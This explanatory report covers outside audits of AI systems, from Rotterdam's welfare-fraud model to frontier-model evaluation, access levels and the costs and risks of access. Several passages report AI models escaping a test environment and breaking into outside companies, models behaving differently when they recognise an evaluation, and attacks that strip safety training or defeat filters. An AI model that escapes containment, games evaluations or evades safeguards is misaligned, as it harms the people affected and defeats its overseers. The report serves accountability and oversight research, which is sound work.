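# Giving outside researchers and auditors access to AI systems, their design choices and the people they affect

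## What an audit with inside access involves

An AI audit systematically examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated claims, expectations or standards. The companies and public agencies that build and use these systems hold most of the evidence an auditor needs, so much of the work is getting access to it.

Between 2017 and 2021 the city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model, built with help from the consultancy Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud. Recipients could see the consequences, a demand for bank statements or a visit from an investigator, but only the city knew which 315 variables fed the score, whose files the model was trained on, and that the cut-off was the top tenth of the list. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes the nearly two years of records requests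 and negotiation it took the newsroom Lighthouse Reports to get inside access.

The reporters obtained an unusually complete set of materials. Rotterdam first sent the source code, a list of the variables with their relative importance, performance evaluations and a handbook for the city's data scientists. It later released the trained model. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent charts of the data as a web page. The page's code contained the real records, minus names and postcodes. Feathers (2023) points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are far less forthcoming. The reporters still had no figures on how accurate the model was for each group, so they could show that it gave women higher scores than men but could not check that gap against actual rates of fraud.

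### Audits and the activities people confuse with them

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a field scan that catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations, found that algorithmic audits "remain poorly defined". It concludes that outsiders can therefore hardly check what a company means when it announces that its product has been audited.

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, use a fairly strict definition of an audit. The auditor must be independent of the team that engineered the system, and the audit must have a specific, named target and explicit expectations. Its purpose must be accountability, meaning that the result should inform a judgement with consequences. Their survey therefore excludes many academic papers that examine fairness in the abstract. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes a looser definition from a recent MIT Press book, "a rigorous and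 systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that pertain to a system. This definition does not require an outside auditor, though Diakopoulos prefers to call a product team's check of its own work an "evaluation" or an "assurance" exercise.

An audit can also examine the system's provider. In *Auditing of AI*, Mökander (2023) distinguishes technology-oriented audits, which test what a system does with different inputs, from process-oriented audits, which assess the provider's governance and quality management. Mökander complains that researchers in the two camps seldom talk to each other.

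An evaluation is narrower in scope than an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises AI systems or the organisations that run them. It reserves "verification" for confirming that one specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Audits draw on both. Rotterdam's own staff evaluated their model and found it 50 percent more accurate at predicting fraud than random selection. That result became audit evidence when the reporters showed the performance curve to outside experts, one of whom, the AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, said the model fell short of what responsible deployment requires.

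In a red-team test, people attack a system to draw out harmful outputs or find weaknesses. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, notes that organisations run these tests either to discover unforeseen harms or to check a particular safeguard. Discovering unforeseen harms takes a broad mix of testers who are free to try what they like, while checking a safeguard may take specialists and a fixed protocol. Either kind of test can provide evidence for an audit, but someone still has to decide beforehand what result would count as a failure.

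An impact assessment is usually a forecast of a system's effects, usually written by the organisation that plans to build or use the system. Colorado's 2024 AI act, as passed, required deployers to describe intended uses, potential risks and their measures against bias. According to Computer Weekly, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, used "impact assessment" for anticipating a system's effects and "impact evaluation" for studying them afterwards.

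Bogen places all these activities on two scales. The first is scope, which runs from open-ended exploration, such as interviews with people whom a system might harm, to the measurement of a single defined number. The second is independence, meaning how far the organisation under examination controls what the assessor looks at and how the findings come out. An activity's place on one scale doesn't determine its place on the other. A company can learn a good deal by measuring one narrow thing about itself, and a complete outsider can start with no fixed hypothesis.

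### Who does the auditing

Auditors are usually classified by how independent they are of the organisation they audit. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains that a first-party auditor works for the organisation, a second-party auditor is a contractor, and a third-party auditor has no relationship with it. The Lighthouse reporters were third-party auditors. Gender Shades was also a third-party audit, and the AI Now Institute uses it as an example. The 2018 study found that software for classifying faces by gender worked markedly better on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women.

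The contract matters because the client can shape the work. AlgorithmWatch, a group that audits online platforms without their cooperation, warns that second-party auditors who adopt their own methods and standards may engage in "audit-washing", or approving a system that has not earned it. AlgorithmWatch was arguing for more room for its own kind of audit, but the conflict of interest it describes is real, and accountants have long faced it.

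These terms are used more loosely for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models no more than about a year behind the best. "Third-party" there commonly means any outside body, including a firm that the developer selects and pays. Brundage and colleagues use the term for auditors who would work from non-public information, which developers now typically share through custom contracts. Under the older definition, many such auditors are second parties. Birhane and colleagues instead call any auditor with a contract internal, even the "independent auditors" that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires for very large platforms. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, are hard to classify under any of these schemes.

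So a reader can tell little from the label alone about who chose the auditor or who could withhold the report. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims for AI systems still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they picked. "Entirely" is too strong, since Brundage and colleagues record that government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. The description is close to accurate for most other assessments that draw on inside information.

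### Four kinds of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took three terms for an auditor's access from software testing and added a fourth. An email spam filter can illustrate all four.

- Black-box access: the auditor can send inputs and see outputs, nothing more. Anyone with an email account has this over a spam filter. Send yourself a hundred messages, change a word at a time, and see which ones land in the junk folder.
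- Grey-box access: the auditor also sees some internal signals. Suppose the filter reports a 93 percent probability of spam next to its verdict. A confident call now looks different from a near miss.
- White-box access: the auditor can inspect or compute on the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers it acquired in training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given message). The auditor could trace which words pushed a message over the line, or retrain the filter a little and watch what changes.
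- Outside-the-box access: the auditor gets what surrounds the model, including documents, code, training data, internal test results, logs and staff. For the filter this would take in the old emails it learned from, the instructions to the people who sorted them, and the engineer who set the threshold.

Outside-the-box access is a separate kind of access rather than a higher level of the other three. An auditor with every document still can't test the model without access to it, and having the weights may not reveal why the developer chose that training data. Rotterdam's disclosures were so useful because they combined the model file with related documents.

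Sources disagree on whether white-box access includes training data, which can cause trouble in a negotiation. Casper and colleagues count training data as outside-the-box. The glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* puts it under white-box access, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes white-box access as typically leaving it out. An offer of "white-box access" should therefore list what it covers. That 2024 paper also gives a rule of thumb for comparing offers: resources aside, the stronger the access, the closer the auditor comes to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. It treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still described black-box access as typical of most outside evaluations.

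### Design choices and the people affected

A design choice is a decision that people made in building or deploying a system and could have made differently, such as what the system predicts, which data it uses and where the cut-off lies. In Rotterdam, someone chose to train the model on data about people the city had already investigated. Someone also chose to include language variables and caseworkers' comments on recipients' physical appearance. The Netherlands Institute of Human Rights considers it indirect discrimination when officials use such language variables to pick out high-risk people. Someone wrote a script to check whether the model flagged too many people of a given age, gender, district or relationship status, but the city never ran it. France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias either, as it confirmed to reporters for Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam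 spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

Deployers make design choices too, sometimes by leaving a setting at its default. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, describe how the American Civil Liberties Union found that Amazon's face-recognition product wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers should have used the 99 percent confidence threshold it recommended for public safety work. They had used 80 percent, which was the product's default. Vecchione and colleagues conclude that an audit is most meaningful when it tests a system under actual conditions of use, and the default setting is a better guide to those conditions than the vendor's recommendation.

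The affected community consists of the people a system acts on or makes decisions about, whether or not they use it or chose it. They are often not the people paying for it. Accenture's customer, for example, was the city of Rotterdam, not its welfare recipients. Employers buy hiring tools to sort applicants, and police forces buy face recognition to use on people who will never see the contract. A customer who dislikes the product can complain to the vendor or stop paying, but an applicant or a welfare recipient has no such influence.

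Mistakes also do much more harm to one side than the other. In Rotterdam, a wrong flag took up some of an investigator's time, but for the recipients it picked out, small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands and in some cases the end of their benefits. Recipients also could not easily object. According to an account carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, government-backed auditors found that citizens had no way to tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and the city paused the model in 2021 after that finding. Rotterdam itself told Lighthouse that it stopped because internal checks had found bias it could not remove. With a consumer chatbot, the person who pays for it is more often the person it affects, though not when someone uses it to defraud a third person.

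### How the work proceeds

An audit with inside access has roughly seven steps.

1. The organisation decides whether to open the system, or a legislature decides for it.
2. The auditor matches the access to the question. This includes two tasks that Birhane and colleagues list separately: finding out which harm to look for, and naming the standard the system should meet.
3. Engineers build a channel through which the auditor can work without the model or personal data leaking out.
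4. The two sides agree terms on scope, payment and publication. Failing that, the auditor invokes a legal right or goes ahead without permission.
5. The auditor examines the design choices.
6. The people the system affects take part in judging it.
7. The auditor publishes, and somebody follows up, preferably a body with the power to demand answers and impose consequences.

In practice, auditors don't keep to this order. The Lighthouse team used more than a dozen interviews with people who had gone through fraud investigations to decide which profiles to run through the model. The profiles included a mother struggling for money and a migrant man in crowded housing. The team also chose a question that their access allowed them to answer, using two measures of fairness because their data could not support anything more ambitious.

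### From paired testers to frontier audits

Testing decision-makers from outside grew out of work on racial discrimination in the United States. Vecchione and colleagues trace it to the 1940s and 1950s, when civic groups and researchers ran studies together and residents often collected the data. In the 1970s the federal housing department sponsored large studies in which testers, matched as closely as possible apart from race, went looking for homes. Later studies used invented CVs instead of human testers. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent such CVs to more than 1,300 job advertisements, and in Mökander's summary those with white-sounding names were 50 percent more likely to get a callback. In the following decade, scholars applied the method to software, using programs that posed as users. Auditing developed separately in finance, where Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act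 of 1844 required directors to give investors audited accounts and a profession formed around the duty. The frontier audits that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 draw more on financial auditing. They have four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best of current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. By October 2026 California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

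These two auditing traditions still have different aims. Mökander observes that activist researchers audit to expose an injustice and provoke a response, while professional firms audit to "produce comfort", a phrase he takes from the accounting scholar Michael Power. Lawmakers who write an audit requirement have to decide which of these aims it should serve.

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group in Washington, describes the range of recent proposals in the United States. Some call for independent audits of certain uses of AI. Others would foster a market of assessors, often called independent verification organisations, to certify models against specific claims or requirements. Another approach is to create a single independent or semi-independent body to do the testing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The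 U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* finds it unsettled who would fund such a body and whether it would have guaranteed access to frontier systems or depend on each lab's discretion. Other proposals would have a government body approve systems before release, or would place outside assessors within AI companies.

The Center for Democracy and Technology supports outside assessment in principle but warns that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change what employers do.

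## The arguments for and against giving auditors access

The widest record of who supports and opposes AI audits comes from a 2023 consultation by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, on how to hold AI companies to account. Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024) reports that companies and advocacy groups submitted more than 1,400 comments. The agency responded in March 2024 with its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*. Commenters broadly agreed that outsiders need more information about AI systems, and they named lack of access to a system's parts as one of the main barriers to accountability. They disagreed over whether anyone should be required to provide that information and access.

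Both industry and its critics disagreed among themselves. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of the same report, lists Anthropic as a supporter of mandatory adversarial testing before release. The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, wanted mandatory audits. OpenAI, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable favoured voluntary measures. Three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and EPIC, distrusted both voluntary schemes and audits. They argued that rules built mainly on auditing, especially by companies themselves or their contractors, tend to strengthen the biggest firms and hinder regulators. NTIA favoured requiring audits of designated high-risk systems wherever regulators have the authority to do so.

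### The case for access

The most common argument concerns who gets to judge a developer's claims.

1. A developer holds most of the evidence about whether its system is safe and works as described.
2. The developer gains from a favourable answer, and from getting it quickly.
3. Other people have little reason to rely on a judgement that an interested party made and nobody else can check.

So someone without that interest needs to see the evidence.

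The second premise can be true even if nobody lies. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow what they examine, or to sign off early to keep a release on schedule. They also point to groupthink, which makes people in a close team keep their doubts to themselves. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning from another industry, since regulators left too much of its certification to the manufacturer and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

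In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic then checked its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Developers can fairly point out that they reported these incidents themselves, and Holz gives them credit for it in *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 article in Science. Holz adds that nobody outside the labs could "discover, reproduce, or verify" what had happened. That is slightly overstated, because Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity. Anthropic's case is stronger evidence for outside access, since the company found the break-ins only after a competitor's announcement prompted it to look.

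An auditor might not have caught any of this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose long before there was a finished model to test, so outsiders who see only the final version would have missed it. The point about timing is sound, although Apollo stands to gain from the paper's conclusion because it tests AI models for a living and has been working towards becoming an embedded evaluator.

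Under this argument, developers can still assess their own systems, as long as they are not the sole judge. They know their systems best, and NTIA expects outside evaluations to start from internal ones. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes outside assessment as a complement to a company's own testing.

A developer could try to meet it by publishing all its evidence for anyone to check. Brundage and colleagues explain why publication can't do the whole job:

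1. Some of the facts that bear on a safety claim are rightly secret, such as a company's analysis of how someone might use its model to make a biological weapon.
2. Publishing those facts would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop.
3. Many of them mean little without expert interpretation anyway.
4. Users, insurers and governments still need grounds for relying on the claim.

Someone with the right expertise therefore has to examine the evidence in private and publish a conclusion. Financial auditors do this with a company's records, most of which its shareholders never see.

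The first premise is the weak point, because companies decide for themselves what to call confidential. NTIA compared the documents that developers had published alongside their models. Meta broke down the training data for its first LLaMA model by source, including the 4.5 percent from the code-sharing site GitHub, but named no specific sources for Llama 2. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave neither the model's size nor its training method. Readers can't tell from such gaps whether a company had to withhold the information or preferred to. Companies could even use confidential audits as an excuse to publish less, though Brundage and colleagues say that companies could and should publish more than they do.

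The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, raises a different objection to private checking. It criticized the White House's plan for testing frontier models, which would keep the criteria, the evaluators and even the names of the companies secret, because everyone else would have to take the word of the White House and the companies. This objection holds against that plan, but not against an audit that keeps its evidence private while making its auditor, scope, criteria and conclusions public. If those are secret too, the audit only replaces one assurance that readers can't check with another.

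The last argument for access is moral. People whose choices affect someone else's income, job or schooling owe that person reasons that he or she can question. When software makes or influences the decision, the reasons lie partly in its design, which only the developer and deployer know. So someone who answers to the affected person needs access to the design. NTIA cites a principle of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that people harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge the result using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. NTIA also counts workers and unions among those who need appropriate access. The American Federation of Teachers asked for teachers, students and parents to be able to review how AI decisions affect the classroom.

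The moral argument calls for more than explaining each person's own case to them, because an explanation of one case can't reveal a pattern. A welfare recipient in Rotterdam might have learned which of her details raised her score, but not that the model scored women higher than men in general. The argument supports access to design records and results more than access to a model's weights, and an auditor who answers only to the deployer doesn't satisfy it.

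### Objections that limit the form of access

Trade secrets, security, privacy, cost and gaming are all real problems. None justifies denying outsiders all access, though each rules out some ways of giving it.

**Trade secrets.** Training methods and data choices are valuable partly because rivals don't know them. An auditor would learn them and may soon work for a rival, so a company could lose its advantage by giving access. The International Center for Law & Economics told NTIA that exposing know-how could have a chilling effect. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that evaluators who review several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge between them.

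However, the International Center was objecting to public transparency duties, and access under a confidentiality agreement avoids much of what it feared. Companies also show their secrets to outsiders fairly often. Brundage and colleagues give the example of mergers, where a "clean team" studies a company's confidential information and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Even then, NTIA notes, trade-secret protection may make it hard for anyone else to replicate an audit. The objection is weaker for public agencies. Rotterdam had no competitors in deciding who got welfare, although its supplier, Accenture, had competitors for the contract.

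**Security.** Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so every extra person with access adds some risk of a disaster. Charnock and colleagues list several smaller dangers. An evaluator who can retrain a model and inspect its safety filters learns how to get around them. The probabilities behind a model's outputs can be enough to work out parts of its architecture. A malicious evaluator with a version that never refuses requests could use it to help with a cyberattack. Someone can also copy much of what a model does without seeing inside it, by training another model on its answers.

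Ordinary customers can already attempt that last kind of copying, so an audit adds little risk unless the model is unreleased. Auditors can often run their analyses through an interface that doesn't give them the weights. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, argues that evaluators who work inside a company can get deeper access under stronger security controls. Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and probably manageable, but concede that some privacy-preserving tools are not yet efficient enough for large-scale use. A developer therefore has good grounds for refusing to send its weights to an auditor's office, but much weaker grounds for refusing to allow an analysis on its own machines.

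**Privacy.** To find out whether a lending model discriminates, an auditor may need loan applicants' personal records. The applicants never agreed to let a stranger read their files, so the audit may wrong the people it is supposed to protect. NTIA answers that researchers usually collect as little as they can, obscure sensitive details before storing them and follow the rules of ethics boards. This helps, but obscuring details can also hide what the auditor is looking for. Privacy was also Rotterdam's stated reason for withholding its training data. In its comment to the consultation, the non-profit OpenMined proposes letting auditors run specific queries on the data without seeing the records, and it makes software for this purpose. An organisation that cites people's privacy to block an audit of how it treats them should at least offer something similar.

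Audits take money and staff time. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that the lightest of their four levels of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and take from several weeks to a few months. The next level might cost $1 million or more, and the top two several million dollars a year. The company also needs staff who know how to set up the safeguards, and Charnock and colleagues observe that it may have nobody with that experience, or nobody with time to spare. They suggest appointing one person to deal with the evaluators and adopting standard terms to shorten negotiations.

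These sums are small for a frontier developer. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, contrasts the "tens of billions" spent on building AI with the "rounding error" spent on overseeing it. Start-ups have more reason to worry. Engine, which represents them, told NTIA that mandatory certification would create a "regulatory moat" around established companies. That is a reason to match the depth of an audit to the risk, but a weak reason to let each company decide whether to be audited, because then the careful companies pay for audits and their competitors don't.

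An auditor who tests a model on the company's systems may reveal the test to the company, which could then game it. If the company keeps the questions and trains its next model on them, the score will rise whether or not the model has improved, and the next audit will be less informative. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that most work on access has protected the developer's security and neglected the evaluator's. To protect the tests, Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest planting distinctive items in the tests so that auditors can later detect whether a model was trained on them. Gaming matters less when the auditor is reading old records, though staff who expect an auditor may start to write their records differently.

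### False reassurance

A critic can accept all those replies and still argue that audits do harm. People tend to assume that an audited system is safe. Many audits can't support that conclusion, and a company that chooses its own auditor has reason to prefer an undemanding one. Letting auditors in may therefore leave the public worse informed than having no audit at all.

Civil-society groups made this case in the NTIA consultation. Mozilla warned of audit-washing, and the Center for Democracy and Technology said that companies may be reluctant to rehire an auditor who does rigorous work. The history of financial auditing supports these concerns. Auditors did not prevent the frauds at Enron and Wirecard, and Brundage and colleagues report a persistent gap between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what auditors think they are doing.

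In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) questions the independence of today's frontier evaluators. He criticises AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members are evaluation organisations. He imagines an evaluator who used to work for the company under evaluation, gets a lucrative job offer from it halfway through, and worries that a harsh report would mean no invitation next time. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's employment check would miss the job offer, and that none of its rules can address the hope of future access. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point more bluntly by describing evaluators as the companies' subordinates.

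Evaluators who work inside a company may also come to like the people there. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, made this point in Krywko's September 2026 Scientific American article, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* He said auditors get a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

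The evaluators have a partial reply. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories said that frontier companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state how much assurance it gives, so that a quick review isn't mistaken for a thorough one. Even with these measures, the company could still choose a different auditor next time, and Brundage and colleagues admit that an auditor may feel that pressure even when the fee is fixed.

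OpenAI's recent conduct shows how much discretion a company keeps over auditors' access. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. On November 16 the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the voluntary step and thinks OpenAI chose the assessors well, but that the agreements fall short of the pledge.

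The objection is therefore strong against access that a company can grant and withdraw at will, and it defeats the case for a weak audit that the company is free to advertise, but it doesn't rule out access altogether. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that commented in the consultation, pointed NTIA to a different model, the New York Federal Reserve, which places a team inside every major bank in the city. A bank can't turn its supervisor away after a critical report. If the fear of losing access corrupts evaluators, that is an argument for giving them access they can't lose by being critical.

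### Access without agreed methods

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, put another objection into the title of a September 2026 article, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. With key AI companies committed to letting evaluators in, it asked how to make sure that the results are useful. The objection can be spelled out like this:

1. A test result supports a claim only if the result would probably have been different had the claim been false.
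2. For many claims about AI systems, above all the claim that a system is safe, experts have not agreed on any test of that kind.

An auditor with every document and every password might then have nothing to report except impressions.

The second premise is well supported. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports from a workshop that many existing evaluation methods work poorly for agents, which are systems that act on their own over time in pursuit of open-ended goals. Commenters told NTIA much the same about audits in general, and they disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before people had agreed on criteria. The accounting firm PwC said that without accepted standards, a reader can't even tell from the word "audit" how much work the auditor did. Giving auditors more material doesn't solve the problem. Chiodo told Krywko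 that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

Test results can be misleading if a model changes its behaviour for evaluators. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model able to recognise an evaluation could behave well during it and differently afterwards. Krywko reports an August 2026 experiment in which the non-profit lab Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models no longer do this, and Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

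Even so, the second premise is much truer of "this system is safe" than of narrower claims. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, suggest asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. Their example is GPQA, a sound and respected set of science questions that people often use to support claims about a model's ability to reason that go well beyond what the questions test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly proposes building audits around specific safety claims that an evaluator can verify or disprove.

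Many important findings don't depend on a test. Establishing that Rotterdam never ran its own bias check, for example, requires access to the files and to someone who can explain them, but not an agreed science of evaluation.

Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, adds that policymakers will make decisions anyway, and that they are far better off with imperfect evidence than with none. This holds only if they know how imperfect the evidence is, since otherwise it gives them false reassurance.

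Methods also improve with use. The federal standards agency NIST has tested commercial face-recognition software since 2002, and NTIA says this work identified differences in accuracy by race and gender across many products. For frontier models, agreement on methods is still basic. One point of consensus in an international network, according to a summary by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, is that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they build the test. Brookings' title is true, but it is not a reason to keep auditors out, because they can hardly develop better methods for systems they aren't allowed to examine.

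### Whether auditors can keep pace

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the development of more capable AI and proposed embedded evaluators to verify that it had. Krywko doubts that auditors are ready for this, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An audit describes a system at one moment and takes weeks or months. Developers may change the system within days, so the report may describe a version that nobody uses any more by the time it appears.

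Formal standards are slower still. NTIA says the main international standards bodies usually take about three years to get from proposal to publication. Evaluators often have very little time with a model. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. Qualified people are also scarce. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and Anthropic told NTIA in 2023 that the people with red-teaming skills worked inside private labs.

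Brundage and colleagues reply that the parts of a company change at different speeds. An auditor could examine its governance and safety culture once or twice a year, look again whenever it trains or releases a model or has a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for the behaviour that changes fastest. Auditors would state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would expire when those conditions no longer held. GovAI similarly recommends continuous assessment inside companies, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. This would keep reports up to date, but it would need more auditors and would not address the problem of models recognising when they are being tested.

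Amodei's proposal is also somewhat circular. A slower industry would give auditors time to catch up, but the auditors would have to confirm that it had slowed. One way is to track how a company uses its computing power, which Brundage and colleagues call technically challenging to do well.

The worry about pace applies mainly to frontier models. Rotterdam used its welfare model for about four years, long enough for outsiders to have audited it several times if the city had let them.

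## Matching the access to the audit question

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim the auditor wants to make. The Lighthouse reporters needed the scores of enough men and women to report that Rotterdam's model gave women higher scores than men. They needed the city's files to report that the city never ran its own bias check, which they could not have learned from more scores.

An auditor can work out the least access that will do in four steps:

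1. Write the finding as a sentence that could turn out to be false, such as "the model gives women higher scores than men".
2. Ask what would look different if the sentence were false, and where the difference would appear: in the outputs, inside the model, or in the organisation's records.
3. Choose the shallowest access that reaches that place, then estimate how many queries, records or interviews it takes to tell the two cases apart.
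4. List what the auditor would still have to take on trust, for instance that the company supplied the model it really uses. If readers would not accept one of those assumptions, ask for the access needed to check it.

An auditor who can't get that access should claim only what the available access can support. For example, queries alone can support "We queried the model for two weeks and found no way to make it do this", but not "The model can't do this".

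### What deeper access adds

Calls for AI audits often left open how much access the auditor should get. In 2021 Google told the European Union, which was drafting its AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. In 2024 Casper and colleagues called that claim unsubstantiated and set out what such tests miss.

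An auditor can find failures by querying a model but can't rule them out, because nobody can try every input. The auditor also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it, which matters if someone might later run the model without the filter.

White-box access lets an auditor search for failures more systematically. The auditor can compute the gradient, which shows how small changes to an input would change the output, and use it to find inputs that make the model fail. Auditors without this access can build an attack on an open model and try it on the closed one, though it may not work there. By 2024 this method had produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, so lacking white-box access makes failures harder to find but not impossible.

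The auditor can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further. Safety training can hide a harmful ability without removing it, and researchers have undone almost all of that training in some language models by fine-tuning them on a small number of examples. Fine-tuning may therefore reveal that a model that seemed unable to help with a crime can do so.

White-box access can also supply evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to users' politics. An auditor without white-box access can only compare the chatbot's answers to conservative and liberal users, but one with it can also train a classifier to predict a user's politics from the model's internal activations. If no classifier can do this, the model has no information on which to base the pandering. This is stronger evidence than finding that the answers are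 similar, although a classifier can also fail because it is poor, and a successful one doesn't prove that the model panders.

Outside-the-box access helps auditors test a system and investigate how developers built it. Developers may have spent weeks or months finding the right settings for fine-tuning a large model, and their code saves auditors from repeating that work. Knowing which tests the company has run lets auditors run different ones. Examining training data can show where a problem came from. Researchers who examined widely used datasets, for example, found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Documents can also show why a developer chose one design over another.

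Casper and colleagues describe what each technique makes possible, but they don't measure how much each extra degree of access improves an audit, or whether an auditor could do as well with more queries.

### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure this with simulated audits. The auditor in their simulations is a small neural network, which they call a probe. Their method has seven steps:

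1. Choose an audit task and the property the auditor wants to find out.
2. Choose a measure of how well the auditor does.
3. Design a probe that turns what the auditor can see into an estimate of that property.
4. Define the resources that might be scarce. Theirs were access to the model, data (the number of queries) and computing power (the size of the probe).
5. Train and test the probe at every combination of those resources.
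6. Repeat this with other probe designs and keep the best score for each combination.
7. Draw level curves, which join the combinations that give equally good audits.

Each curve joins the combinations of access and queries that give equally good audits. If a curve runs from deep access with few queries to shallow access with many, an auditor can trade access for queries. More access doesn't improve the audit where a curve runs parallel to the access axis.

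The lowest level of access in these experiments is the model's final output. The next level adds the raw score or probabilities behind that output. Further levels add the hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of the network's calculation, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input.

#### Estimating a fairness gap

For the first task, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data and deliberately gave them a wide range of biases. The auditor had to estimate the difference between a classifier's average prediction for two groups:

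gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

They scored the auditor by mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimate and the truth. An auditor who estimates a gap of 0.25 when the real gap is 0.20 has an error of 0.05.

Going from 4 queries to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. Seeing inside the classifier cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference in outputs, and the auditor's main problem is having too few of them. Under ordinary sampling theory, with *m* people from each group and approval rates near one half, a simple comparison of the two rates is typically off by about √(0.5/*m*). That is 0.10 with 50 people in each group and 0.01 with 5,000.

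The records also have to be good enough to answer the audit question. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated fairness audits of two models, which predicted reoffending and health coverage. They compared audits that used summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, and individual records alone. Cutting down or anonymising the individual records could sharply increase the auditor's errors. Group totals can tolerate some added noise because one person's record hardly changes them, but an auditor who receives only totals has to trust whoever calculated them.

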